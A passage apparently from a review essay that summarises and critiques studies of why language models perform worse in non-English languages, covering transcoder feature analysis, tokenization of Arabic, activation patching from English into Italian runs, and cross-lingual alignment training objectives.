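*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* examines failures in small models whose training-data mix is known. English did best even when all five languages had equal shares of the data, so a language can lag behind even when its training data isn't scarce. Harrasse and colleagues describe three weaknesses in different parts of the network.

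The first proposed cause of the errors is weak features in the late layers, which determine the output words. The researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German alone, then checked which dictionary features had changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, where the altered features had become stronger and raised the probability of words in the chosen language. The researchers infer that these features were too weak before the extra training. But extra training on Arabic text would strengthen features for Arabic words in almost any model, so the change doesn't prove that weak output features caused the errors.

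Weak groups of features in the middle layers are a second cause of failure. For the prompt asking for the opposite of "men", two groups compete, one that relates men to women and one that copies "men" from the prompt. English activated the first group more strongly than the other languages did, and the gap narrowed but didn't close as the training mix became more balanced. When the researchers strengthened the first group and suppressed the copying one, the model correctly answered prompts it had failed. They tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction to find what worked. Such a strong push towards features about women might produce "women" even if the first group's weakness hadn't caused the failure.

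The third weakness begins with how the vocabulary splits words. The Arabic "al-radar" ("the radar") becomes "al-r", "ad" and "ar", none of which has a meaning of its own. The researchers counted 89% of Arabic fragments as meaningless in this way, compared with 58% in English. The first few layers therefore use their capacity to reassemble words. In languages with more splitting, the input tokens were also more weakly connected to the features needed for the answer. On a prompt that lists sports and asks for their category, the balanced model failed only in Arabic, and strengthening the group of features for sports corrected the failure.

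An unfair vocabulary doesn't seem to be the reason. Harrasse and colleagues compared how finely the shared vocabulary splits text in each language with how finely a vocabulary made for that language alone does. The ratios ranged from 0.96 for French to 1.06 for Arabic, so a dedicated vocabulary would have helped Arabic very little. The usual method of building a vocabulary, which merges characters that often occur together, handles Arabic poorly because Arabic attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to its words and changes the vowels inside them.

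Arabic nevertheless developed the same rise in shared features in the middle layers. Splitting weakened the input to those layers but did not keep the language out of the shared space. A scarce language has both disadvantages in most released models, because its words are rare in the text developers use to build the vocabulary and in the training data.

### Copying English activations into failed questions

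None of these comparisons shows that better alignment would produce better answers. Ravisankar and colleagues tested this on individual questions in Llama 3.1 8B. They first compared questions the model answered correctly in both English and another language with questions it answered correctly only in English. The questions answered correctly in both languages were better aligned in 30 of 33 combinations of language, test and alignment measure, though only eight of the differences were statistically significant.

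They then tried to correct the model's Italian answers to 148 reading-test questions that it had answered correctly in English but not in Italian. For each question, they ran the English version, copied one layer's vector at the second-to-last token, and put it in the same position in the Italian run. Doing this at layer 14 of 32 corrected 68.9% of the answers.

To test whether a copied vector carried only the letter of the answer, the researchers also copied vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. After they subtracted the effect of these controls, 41.2% remained that depended on the content of the matching question. The Italian run could therefore use a representation built from English text, which is good evidence of sharing in the later layers.

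The experiment is weaker evidence that poor alignment caused the errors, because the English vector contains the result of having read the passage correctly and so could repair an Italian run that had misread the passage for any reason. The experiment also covered only languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports, the most distant of which were Hindi and Thai. In a language the model was barely trained on, the later layers might be unable to use the English vector, or might depend on it even more.

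### Training a model to align its languages

Liu and Niehues did include weaker languages, and tried to improve their alignment directly. They trained Llama 3 to label the parts of short commands, such as the time or the place, using examples in five well-resourced languages. Between steps of this training, they added an alignment objective at layer 16 of 32:

alignment loss = −log(e^s(a, b) / sum of e^s(a, v) over all sentences v in the batch)

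Here a and b are the averaged vectors of a sentence and its translation, and s is their cosine similarity, optionally multiplied by a constant. The loss falls when a sentence moves closer to its translation or further from other sentences. The researchers then tested the model in 15 languages for which it had no labelled examples, scoring it by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Languages aligned with English | Average gain in those languages | Average in the 15 untrained languages |
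|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2 |
| Welsh, Javanese, Swahili, Tagalog, Japanese | +3.8 | 61.7 |
| Greek, Hindi, Thai, Turkish | +1.1 | 61.4 |
| Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese | +0.7 | 60.4 |

The first group consists of the languages in which an earlier model scored worst on this task, so it includes Japanese. These languages gained the most, in some cases from only a few hundred translated sentences, but they also had the most room to improve, and the well-resourced group already had labelled examples in training. The average gain across the five untrained languages in non-Latin scripts was only 0.5 points. Liu and Niehues suspect that word splitting is the cause, since an average over meaningless fragments may represent a sentence poorly.

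The size of the gains doesn't follow the change in alignment. In Llama 3, the share of translations that the model could match rose from 39% to 73%, while the average score in the untrained languages rose by 1.5 points. In Qwen 2.5, matching didn't improve (20.9% before and 20.5% after), yet the five weakest languages gained 4.9 points. Perhaps the model benefited simply from training on some Welsh and Javanese text. Training it on the same sentences without the alignment objective would show how much the text alone contributes.

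In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (March 2026), Veitsman, Liu and Schütze further trained XLM-R, an encoder with 270 million parameters, on translated text in one of four language pairs, three of which included Kazakh. They used objectives that aligned sentences or words, ordinary prediction of hidden words, and every combination of these. They then trained each model on a task in English and tested it in nine other languages.

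With the model frozen and only a small classifier trained on top, aligning sentences improved topic classification by 10 to 15 points from a base of 72%. Predicting hidden words in the same text changed it by between −4 and +2 points, so exposure to the text alone can't explain that gain. For part-of-speech tagging, predicting hidden words helped more, adding 6 to 10 points, while aligning sentences added 1 to 4. Aligning words alone made three of the four models worse at tagging or left them almost unchanged.

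Training the whole model on the task, as researchers usually do, removed nearly all of the benefit. Topic classification started at 88%, and no combination of objectives raised it by more than 1 point or lowered it by more than 4. Alignment seems to make information easier for a simple classifier to use, but full training can extract that information without alignment.

Veitsman and colleagues found that alignment training and task training often pulled the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions, rather than the opposite directions they had expected. This was especially so when one concerned sentences and the other concerned words. When the directions are perpendicular, a small step in one has little effect on progress in the other, which fits the small changes in accuracy better than a conflict would.

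The order of training may explain part of the difference from Liu and Niehues, who kept aligning the languages while the model learned the task. Veitsman and colleagues aligned them first, so later training could undo the alignment. Both experiments started from models that were already trained, and neither tested a language with as little data as Oromo or Jinghpaw, for which even a few hundred reliable translations can be hard to find.
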